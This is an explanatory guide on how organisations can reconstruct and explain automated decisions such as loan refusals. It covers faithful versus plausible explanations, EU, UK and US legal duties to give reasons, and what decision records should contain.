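# Explaining automated business decisions: reconstructing why an AI system acted, and when to add a human reviewer

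## What it means to explain an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software makes about a case, or that a person makes by merely applying the software's output. Lenders use automated decisions to refuse loans, employers to reject job applicants, payment companies to stop transfers and insurers to settle claims. Explaining such a decision means saying why it came out as it did, in terms the recipient can understand and check. Laws in the European Union, the United States and elsewhere require organisations to do this for some decisions. The research field behind the technical methods is called explainable AI, or XAI. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) traces the label to a 2016 programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, though the work goes back to at least the early 1990s.

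### A refused applicant asks why

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month and refuses 3,000. A language model, an AI system that takes in and produces text, reads the payslips and bank statements that each applicant uploads and enters a monthly income. A credit score then combines that income with debts, missed payments and other data to estimate the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender's staff used machine learning to fit the score's formula to the records of past borrowers, rather than writing it by hand. The software refuses the loan if the estimate is 0.90 or lower.

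One of the 3,000 writes to ask why she was refused. Her payslip shows 3,200 a month, but the language model entered 2,300. Her score was 0.87, and the software refused her. Her question has four parts, and the lender may be able to answer only some of them.

*Reconstruction* means using evidence to establish afterwards which inputs, system version, rules and people produced the decision. The lender has to find the documents the applicant uploaded, the income the language model entered, the score, and the cut-off in force that day, and check whether any member of staff looked at the case. The lender can do this without a theory of how either model works, but only if somebody kept the evidence.

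The question of *cause* is what in the system produced the result. The lender can replace 2,300 with 3,200, leave everything else unchanged and run the score again. If the new score is 0.93, the misread income made the difference, and the lender has a counterfactual explanation, a statement of which change to the inputs would have changed the decision. Why the language model wrote 2,300 is also a question of cause, but it is much harder to answer.

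Whether the refusal was right under the lender's own policy is a question of *justification*. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) distinguishes the actual decision from two kinds of correct decision. The actual decision compares the model's estimate for the stored data, $\hat p(\tilde x)$, with the cut-off $\tau$. The "epistemically correct" decision compares the true probability of repayment given the applicant's real characteristics, $p(x)$, with the same cut-off. The "normatively correct" decision depends on whether she would actually repay, which is what the lender cares about but cannot observe in advance. The stored data $\tilde x$ contained the wrong income, so the estimate of 0.87 was not based on her real characteristics. The corrected estimate of 0.93 is good evidence that the lender misjudged her by its own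 standard, although it is still only the model's estimate and nobody can look up $p(x)$. Under these definitions, a lender can also follow its policy perfectly and still turn away good borrowers. If a hundred applicants each have a true repayment probability of 0.89, the lender refuses them all, although about 89 would have repaid.

An *explanation*, in the everyday sense, is what the lender can tell her. If the letter gives the reason as "income too low for the amount requested", it matches the calculation but hides the error. If it gives the income that the lender used, 2,300, she can quickly find the error by checking her payslip. She doesn't need the formula or its weights. Górski (2026) argues in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that such technical details give a consumer nothing to act on, and cites experiments in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output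 of standard explanation tools.

Recipients want different kinds of explanation. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, lists six types: the reasons for the outcome, who is responsible, which data went in, fairness, safety and performance, and impact. It also separates outcome-based explanations, which cover one decision, from process-based ones, which cover whether the organisation designed and ran the system responsibly. An auditor will mostly ask for process-based explanations, which would do little to help an applicant whose payslip was misread.

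Organisations that already have to give reasons often give incomplete ones. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) examined 25 statements of reasons that online platforms had filed in an EU database after restricting content or accounts. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The sample is small, a language model did the coding with only the author checking it, and content moderation differs from lending, but a lender that gives only "income too low" as its reason leaves the same gap.

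### Whether justification is enough

Several recent authors emphasize justifying a decision over identifying its cause. Tajouri and colleagues say that an explanation describes how a decision was made, while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between the motivating reason that moved an agent to act and the normative reason that would make the act right. They argue that people can trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it works, and they trust it because of clinical testing and credible institutions. Transparency also doesn't make a bad rule acceptable. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu imagine a simple, fully open algorithm for allocating donor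 organs that lowers a patient's chances for driving a red sports car, and understanding that algorithm would reduce trust in it. Górski similarly points out that the law expects judges to provide facts, rules and an argument, not an account of which neurons fired.

These arguments work well for deciding whether to use a system at all, but they help less with a single case. The lender could show that its score is accurate and its cut-off sensible, and the applicant's refusal would still be wrong because one input was incorrect. Freiesleben and colleagues include incorrect data among the kinds of evidence that, by the decision maker's own norms, should overturn a decision. Other kinds include relevant facts that the model never received and conflicting predictions from equally well-supported models.

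Wrong inputs are not a rare accident either. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 factors. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that if the people who enter them mistype 1% of the time, more than half of all surveys contain an error. (With independent errors and exactly 130 factors the share is about 73%.)

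Knowing what caused a decision does not settle whether it was justified, though. Freiesleben and colleagues show that the usual explanation methods, even combined with a person's sound intuitions about lending, can reveal that the model errs somewhere among similar cases, but not that it erred in this one. The lender therefore needs both an account of what drove the score and a policy for judging whether the result was a mistake.

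### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation of what drove the score can be *plausible*, meaning that it sounds right, without being *faithful*, meaning that it names what produced the decision. Suppose the refused applicant had also missed a card payment last year, which would be a plausible reason to refuse a loan. If deleting the missed payment leaves the score at 0.87, but correcting the income raises it to 0.93, then the faithful explanation is the income figure, not the missed payment.

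Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the reader relies on it, and that people cannot detect the fault by reading. They illustrate this with a fictional system that highlights words in a text as its "reasons". It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions with the system's help, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how it reached its answers. So a drop in complaints after the lender rewrites its refusal letters is no evidence that the letters are true. The lender would get better evidence by changing an input and checking what happens to the score.

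Some evidence suggests that more plausible explanations also tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) found a positive correlation between the plausibility of language models' explanations, as judged by another language model, and their faithfulness on a separate measure. The authors urged caution because the sample was small, and the models are now two years old. Even a strong correlation across models would be of little help in determining whether a particular letter is true.

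An explanation simpler than the system it describes probably can't be perfectly faithful, because simplifying loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

How faithful an explanation can be depends a good deal on where it comes from. An *interpretable model* is one whose own calculation a person can follow. Tajouri and colleagues give a small example in which a higher score means more risk:

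$$\text{Score} = 0.5 \cdot \text{recent defaults} - 0.2 \cdot \text{income} - 0.3 \cdot \text{credit history}$$

The lender refuses applicants who score above a threshold, and anyone who knows an applicant's three values can see what each contributed to the score. A *post-hoc explanation*, by contrast, comes from a separate method applied afterwards, because nobody can read the model directly. In the same authors' example, the model is a neural network. A method called LIME feeds it slightly altered versions of one applicant's data, records the scores and fits a simple formula to them. That formula gives most weight to recent defaults. It describes how the network behaves for applicants similar to this one, but it is a different model from the one that refused the loan.

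Rudin's objection starts from that difference. If the substitute matched the original everywhere, the organisation could use it in place of the original. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. If the disagreements were spread evenly across the lender's cases, the lender would be explaining 300 of its 3,000 monthly refusals with a model that would have approved the loan.

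Two models can produce similar results for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history. ProPublica's model could therefore predict the scores fairly well while relying on a factor that COMPAS never used.

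Rudin recommends interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. She argues that they often lose a negligible amount of accuracy on structured data with meaningful variables. For example, a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. Babic and colleagues welcome such models where they exist, but note that they are hard to build for text and images. The lender might well be able to replace its credit score with a model that a person can read, but a short formula can't process payslips. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that someone has to test any claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", and this applies to the replacement credit score too.

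### What an organisation can know about its system

When a system uses written rules or a scorecard, an organisation can know nearly everything about why a decision was made. People chose the rules (such as "subtract 20 points for less than a year in the current job"), so anyone who has the inputs and the version of the rules in force at the time can repeat the calculation and see what caused the decision. The calculation doesn't show whether the rules are good ones.

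A lender can only partly explain a score from a predictive model that learned from data. The model's formula is normally fixed once training ends, and the same version should return the same score for the same inputs, so the lender can check that the model produced a score of, say, 0.87. But the formula may combine its inputs in thousands of ways, too many for anyone to keep in mind, so the lender has to estimate which ones mattered.

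Decisions made with language models are even harder to explain. These models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same payslip may yield 2,300 on one run and 3,200 on the next. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as databases or payment systems, also depends on what those tools returned at the time. Either can give a fluent account of its reasons, but that account is also generated text and may not reflect how the output was produced. A Canadian bill would have required the "reasons or principal factors" behind a prediction, but Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone can produce these for large language models. The lender can still check the income figure against the payslip without knowing why the model got it wrong, but an agent's assessment of a whole application can't be checked so easily.

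Each of the lender's refusals involves a language model, then a predictive model, then a written cut-off. Complete records of the score and the cut-off would not have shown that the payslip was misread.

### Who holds the evidence

An organisation that uses an AI system in its business is the *deployer*, and the company that develops the system and places it on the market is the *provider*. The hypothetical lender built its own credit score but buys its language model as a service. The lender holds the uploaded documents, the income figures the model returned, the scores, the cut-off and the record of its staff's actions. The provider holds the language model, the details of its training and its version history. If the provider replaced the model between the refusal and the complaint, the lender may be unable to run the version that processed the payslip.

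Secrecy also makes automated decisions harder to explain. Rudin notes that a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because it is proprietary. Górski adds that when several companies share the work, each may know little about how the system operates outside its own part. Górski also notes that European courts have generally let companies withhold source code and exact parameters while disclosing the categories of data and the main factors.

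A business that buys an AI system keeps the primary responsibility for ensuring that it can produce an appropriate explanation, according to the ICO's *Organisational roles and functions for explaining AI*, which the regulator is now reviewing after a change in the law. The buyer may need a supplementary model if an off-the-shelf product has no explanation built in. The lender is therefore responsible for evidence that it only partly holds, and it has to secure the rest before anyone complains because, according to Brandes, a reader cannot tell an accurate record written afterwards from a rationalisation.

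An organisation in the lender's position needs to know whether it could establish the inputs, versions, rules and people involved in any of last month's 3,000 refusals. If it could not, it also needs to know whether adding a human reviewer would help while it fixes that. A reviewer who compared the payslip with the entered income would have caught this error, but one who saw only the income figure and the score would have had no reason to disagree with the refusal.

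## What the law requires an organisation to explain

The explanation the lender owes the refused applicant depends on where she lives and, in several places, on whether a person had a real part in the refusal. In the European Union, she can ask which of her data the lender used and how. In the United States, the lender must give her its main reasons for refusing credit or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender could comply with the US rules without telling her that it recorded her income as 2,300.

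### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria case

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The recitals, explanatory passages before the articles, give the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

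The GDPR doesn't define that phrase. The fullest interpretation is in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose the logic. The agency had told her only her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

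In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this was not enough for CK to understand how the agency had calculated her score. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the judgment. The city refused, saying the agency had met its obligations, although the agency had sent her nothing new since the judgment. So she sued again, this time in the Administrative Court of Vienna.

That court noticed a more serious problem. The information the agency had given CK, including the score, showed very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had led to the conclusion that she could not be relied on for €10 a month. If so, the explanation was worse than incomplete, because it described something other than the assessment that had cost her the contract. The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should hand over. The expert's minimum was:

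- the personal data that the agency had turned into scoring factors, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the agency had given CK for each factor
- the exact ranges within which different data earn the same value (an age band, for instance).

The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so she could check whether the information was accurate. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required.

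### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a person in CK's position can require an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. She must be able to understand which of her personal data the organisation used. The organisation must explain this concisely and in plain language, however complex the processing is.

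Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the duty, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have been enough by itself. Under the ruling, the lender also cannot satisfy the duty by sending the applicant a long technical document and leaving her to find the relevant part.

The words "actually applied" matter most for CK. If the Vienna court confirmed that the real profiling differed from what the agency had told her, the agency had to explain the real profiling, including why the two results differed. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the law requires a faithful explanation, so a plausible account of how such scores usually work would not be enough.

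The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could find a counterfactual explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible. Such an explanation would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender could write to its applicant: "We recorded your monthly income as 2,300. If we had recorded 3,200, we would have approved the loan."

The Court, however, left it to the national court to decide whether a counterfactual was good enough in CK's case, and it didn't make counterfactuals compulsory. A lender also has some choice over which one to give. It could probably tell the same applicant, truthfully, that she would have passed with smaller debts, and she would then start paying off loans instead of checking her payslip. A different part of Article 15 protects her against this by giving her the right to see the personal data that an organisation holds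 about her. The Court pointed to that right as the means of checking whether the data are correct. If she uses it, the lender has to show her the 2,300 even if it leaves income out of its explanation.

It's less clear how the ruling applies to language models. The lender cannot explain why its language model read 3,200 as 2,300, but it can tell the applicant that a language model read her payslip and entered 2,300, and that the credit score used this figure. That is probably enough for a single number taken from a document, although the judges were ruling on a credit agency's scoring and may not have had language models in mind. An agent that assessed the whole application would be a harder case, because telling her "An AI system reviewed your file" would not explain which data counted or how.

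### Trade secrets and checking the explanation

The Vienna court had worried that if CK could not verify what she was told, any organisation could send false information and the right would be useless. The Court of Justice gave her only part of what the expert had proposed. She can check her own data, but other people's scores are their personal data, and the agency said its method was a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that an organisation which believes information is protected on either ground must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

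An Austrian law denied access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR rules out such a provision because the competing interests must be weighed case by case. Its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), gives the same account and adds that the judgment binds other national courts facing a similar issue.

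An applicant can therefore rarely prove on her own that an explanation is false, but a regulator or judge may be able to. If the lender's contract with the language model's provider forbids it to disclose anything about the model, the lender may be legally required to hand over material that it has promised to keep secret or has never received. It would do better to settle this when it signs the contract.

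### Scores on which someone else relies

The score a company uses to refuse a customer often comes from another company. The Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21). A bank had refused a loan after receiving the applicant's score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its business customers took the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

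The court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that it didn't know how the agency calculated the score. The applicant would get an explanation from neither. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court of Justice relied on the earlier ruling when it said that people cannot properly contest a decision until they understand the reasons for it.

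The hypothetical lender built its own score, so it cannot leave the explanation to a credit agency. If it bought the score instead and refused nearly everyone below the cut-off, the agency would owe explanations too. The *SCHUFA* ruling probably doesn't apply to the company that supplies the language model, because the model reads documents and doesn't estimate whether anyone will repay.

The ruling also weakens the common defence that a member of staff signed the refusal. If a loan officer only confirms what the score indicates, the decision is in substance automated. But if the officer weighs the application and could approve it, the decision is no longer based solely on automated processing. Article 22 then doesn't apply, and the applicant can still see her own data but has a much weaker right to an explanation. Article 15(1)(h) requires information about the logic "at least in those cases"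 that Article 22 covers, which leaves room to argue that the duty extends further, but the Court's ruling was about automated decisions.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, fills part of that gap, because its right to an explanation also covers decisions that people take with the help of an AI system. Most of its relevant duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including judging a person's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. It makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so a system that stops suspicious payments often won't count as high-risk. For insurance, the list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies but doesn't mention settling claims.

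For high-risk systems, four articles deal with the evidence and the people needed to explain a decision:

- Under Article 12, the provider has to build the system so that it automatically records events while it runs.
- Article 13 obliges the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output, and to supply instructions for use.
- Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively. They need to understand its limits, be aware of automation bias, which is the tendency to accept a system's output despite evidence that it is wrong, and be able to disregard or override the output.
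- Under Article 26, the deployer must give oversight to competent people, keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

None of these four articles applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain them. They will apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to systems built into products covered by EU product-safety law from 2 August 2028.

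Many existing systems may be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the requirements will cover stand-alone systems that were on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them after that date. A lender that stops changing its credit-scoring system in November 2027 could therefore be exempt from Articles 12 to 14 for years. Retraining the system on data from new borrowers might end the exemption, depending on how much the design changes.

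### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 of the Act gives a person the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies whether a human or the software took the final step, but only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR comes first for fully automated refusals.

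Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the postponement that Cuatrecasas describes covers only Chapter III. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 has passed, so Article 86, read by itself, is already in force. If a loan officer looked at an AI-generated score last month and then refused an applicant, the applicant could ask the lender to explain the score's role in the decision.

There are good arguments that she would fail. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until Article 6 applies, a lender can argue that its system is not legally high-risk. It can also argue that the provider doesn't yet have to supply the Article 13 information that a deployer would need to give an answer. If the exemption for systems already on the market extends to the whole Act, as the wording of Article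 111 suggests, it would also cover Article 86.

The right in Article 86 is hard to operate without the classification rule, and it seems unlikely to have much practical effect before December 2027. The opposing argument is that the article refers to systems "listed in Annex III", which already exists, and that lawmakers could have explicitly delayed the right when they rewrote the dates. This argument has some force because they changed the timetable in detail. An organisation that wants to be safe could answer requests for an explanation anyway. If it can already explain its fully automated refusals under the GDPR, describing the role of the same score in a loan officer's decision should take little extra work.

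Regulation 2026/1744 did not amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the European Commission separately proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a contract can make an automated decision "necessary" even where a person could have taken it. The change would make it easier to justify using automation, but it would not reverse the Court's decision on what an explanation must contain.

### The United Kingdom

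The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which prohibited significant automated decisions with some exceptions, with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles allow most of these decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, and keep tighter limits for those that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity.

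Article 22A defines a decision as based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. To judge that, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision by profiling. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must give the person information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Under Article 22D, ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful human involvement.

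A UK lender that refuses 3,000 people a month by software alone must give all of them the safeguards in Article 22C. If a real reviewer assesses every refusal before it is issued, those safeguards no longer apply, though applicants keep their right to see their data. The Court of Justice decided *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* after the UK had left the EU, so UK courts may take it into account but don't have to follow it. The ICO is still reviewing its published guidance on explanations, so that guidance is not yet a firm substitute.

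### Credit refusals in the United States

American law on credit refusals is older and more specific, and it applies equally whether a person or software makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids discrimination in lending and, since 1976, has required lenders to give reasons for refusals. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is responsible for Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules.

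The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A refusal notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can have them if she asks within 60 days. The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. For example, the hypothetical lender could not simply tell its applicant that she scored 0.87 and needed more than 0.90.

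Under the CFPB's official comments on the section, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, such as "age of automobile", even if the applicant would find it odd. The CFPB considers more than four reasons unlikely to help her. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it may write "length of residence" without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

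ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows how precise a reason has to be. A bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and steady, sufficient income because it couldn't establish that the income would continue. The bank asked whether it could give "insufficient income" as the reason. The journal said no, because the amount of income was not the problem, and suggested wording such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income".

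For the applicant with the misread payslip, "income too low for the amount requested" would probably satisfy Regulation B, because the lender did score her on too low an income. But that reason hides the error, which fits poorly with one of the rule's purposes. According to the Senate report on the 1976 amendments, reasons were meant to help consumers correct a lender's mistake when it had acted on wrong information. The lender is free to include the income figure it used.

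### Choosing the principal reasons

Regulation B allows more than one method for finding the principal reasons behind a score. The CFPB's official *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable methods and allows any other that gives substantially similar results. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average for that factor, and identify the factors on which she fell furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

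The two can disagree. Suppose another lender uses a points scorecard with a pass mark of 110, and an applicant scores 95:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 48 | 18 | 50 | 20 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 27 | 2 | 50 | 25 |
| Existing debts | 40 | 36 | none | 38 | none |

The applicant's main problem is income when she is compared with people who just passed, but missed payments when she is compared with all applicants. This is because most applicants have no missed payments, while those who just passed often do. Both methods are acceptable, but a lender that gives only one reason would send her a different letter depending on which it used. Listing both factors would avoid most of this inconsistency.

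Neither calculation tests whether a factor made the difference between approval and refusal. Both also require each factor to have its own points. A machine-learned score like the hypothetical lender's may not assign points to each factor, so the lender would first have to estimate them.

### The withdrawn federal guidance

In Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB once advised that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so leaves it unable to give specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions. A lender's failure to understand its own methods was no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for some models.

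A year later, the regulator addressed the checklists of common reasons in its sample forms. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2023) told lenders that use AI that ticking a box on these lists is enough only if the reason is specific and indicates a principal reason for the refusal (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials*, 2023).

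The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It wrote in the Federal Register (2025) that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it would not enforce or rely on the documents while it reviewed them. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, updated in April 2026, still listed both as withdrawn.

This changes less than it may seem to, because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, neither of which contains an exception for complicated models. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* describes circulars as statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on anyone outside the agency. A lender that can't tell which factors mattered can't name the principal ones, so the 2022 circular's conclusion mostly follows from the regulation itself.

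The CFPB has since amended Regulation B but left the official comments on refusal reasons in place. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes that took effect on 21 July 2026. The CFPB removed the provisions that supported liability for neutral policies with discriminatory effects, narrowed the rule against discouraging applicants, and restricted some special lending programmes.

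In the same 2025 notice, the CFPB announced that it was cutting its own enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that state authorities and other federal agencies also have powers in this area. One of those agencies is the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports the view of the advocacy group Better Markets that the OCC's AI framework ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons. For now, a lender whose letters give vague reasons for refusing credit may face less risk from federal regulators than it did in 2023, though its legal duty is the same.

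### Adding a person to an American credit decision

A lender that adds a human reviewer must still give reasons under Regulation B, and the notice can become more complicated. If a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to what that person actually reviewed in the applicant's record. If the lender combines a score with human judgment, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, according to the CFPB's comments.

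Suppose the lender sends every application that scores above 0.85 and up to 0.90 to a loan officer, and automatically refuses those at 0.85 or below. An applicant who scores 0.80 gets reasons based on the score. If an applicant scores 0.87 and the officer also refuses her, her reasons must come from both the score and the officer's assessment, because her score was neither high enough for approval nor low enough for refusal. If an officer refuses someone who scored 0.93, the reasons must come from the officer's own assessment, even if the officer considered factors already used in the score. The lender therefore needs to know what its officers relied on as well as what its software did, and an officer who writes only "agree with score" has not recorded that.

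These rules cover credit. No general federal law requires an American employer to tell a rejected job applicant why an AI system ranked her low, but an employer that relied on a background report must tell her about the report.

### Colorado and California

Some states go further, including Colorado, whose amended AI law takes effect on 1 January 2027. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that banks will have to disclose clearly that they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give them a way to correct inaccuracies. This rule is better than Regulation B for the misread payslip, because the data would include the 2,300. Banks in Colorado will need to store the inputs to every refusal in a form they can show customers, which many may not do now.

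California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025 and gave businesses that already use it until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing and employment. A consumer can ask for information about the technology's logic and how the business used its output to make a decision about her. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a business can avoid them by giving the decision to a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The state's privacy law also exempts personal information that federal financial-privacy law already covers, so the rules will affect many lenders' hiring more than their lending.

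### Who has to explain what

The last column of the table matters most to an organisation that is thinking of adding a reviewer because it cannot explain its system.

| Law | Who must explain | What | To whom | Does a human decision-maker remove the duty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation that decides, or a scoring agency on whose score it strongly relies | The procedure and principles actually applied, and which personal data it used | The person affected, on request | Largely, if the person really decides. The right to see one's own data remains |
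| EU: AI Act Article 86 (practical effect doubtful before December 2027) | The deployer of a high-risk system in Annex III | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected, on request | No |
| UK: Articles 22A to 22D | The organisation that decides | Information about the decision, with a chance to contest it and obtain human intervention | The person affected | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful. The right to see one's own data remains |
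| US: ECOA and Regulation B | The lender | The specific principal reasons | Every refused credit applicant, in the notice or on request | No. The person's own reasons may have to go into the notice |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Banks, among others | The use of AI, the data behind a refusal and a way to correct them | The customer | Check the statute before relying on a reviewer |
| California, compliance by January 2027 | Businesses under the state's privacy law | The logic of the technology and how its output affected the decision | The consumer, on request | Yes, if the person understands the output, weighs other information and can change the result |

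## Keeping records and testing whether a decision can be reconstructed

An organisation can meet these duties only if it can find out what happened in a particular case. The hypothetical lender can tell its applicant that it used an income of 2,300 if somebody stored that figure. It can discover that the figure was wrong only if somebody also kept her payslip. The lender can test how often its records are sufficient by picking old refusals at random and asking someone to reconstruct them from the files.

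### What a decision record must hold

A decision record is the information an organisation stores about a decision when making it, so that someone can reconstruct the decision later. Most business software already produces logs, but these often omit how the decision was reached. TechTarget, a trade publication, distinguishes an ordinary audit trail, which records who approved what and when, from a "decision trail", which also records the available evidence, how the AI system interpreted it and what the approver saw.

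The lender needs eight kinds of information about each refusal:

| Item | In the applicant's case | Question that nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as the system saw them | Her payslip, the income of 2,300 and every other value that went into the score | Did the system work from correct data? |
| Source of each input | The language model for her income, a credit agency for missed payments | Where did an error come from, and who else may it have affected? |
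| Model and prompt versions | The versions of the language model and the score, and the instructions (the prompt) sent with her payslip | Would the same system produce the same result again? |
| Threshold and policy in force | Approve only above 0.90 | Did the lender follow its own rules? |
| Output | A score of 0.87 | How close was she to approval? |
| What any reviewer saw and did | No reviewer looked at the case | Did a person really decide, and on what basis? |
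| Action executed | The refusal letter, with its exact wording | Did the lender do what the system had decided? |
| Times | When she uploaded the payslip, when each model ran and when the letter went out | Which versions and rules applied, and did any review come before the refusal took effect? |

The lender should store a copy of the inputs rather than a link to its customer database, because the database records can change. If the applicant complains and a clerk changes her income in the database to 3,200, an investigator who follows the link will find that income next to a score of 0.87 and may wrongly conclude that the score is faulty.

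A score also means little without the threshold that applied at the time. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) describes a payment that goes through with a fraud score of 0.72 because the threshold for review is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, the company has to check whether the model scored it correctly and whether 0.75 was a sensible threshold for that kind of payment. It can't check the threshold if it stored only the score.

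In the same paper, Solozobov distinguishes records that are enough to replay a decision from records that are enough to judge it. *Replay* means running the same system version on the stored inputs to see whether the decision recurs. With the income of 2,300, the other inputs and the right version of the score, the lender can reproduce the 0.87 exactly. It also needs the payslip to see that the decision was wrong.

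A human review record such as "approved by reviewer 14" doesn't show whether the reviewer had the payslip on screen or only the income figure and the score. The lender should therefore store the screen contents, or at least a list of the documents the reviewer opened. It should also record any change the reviewer made and the reason for it.

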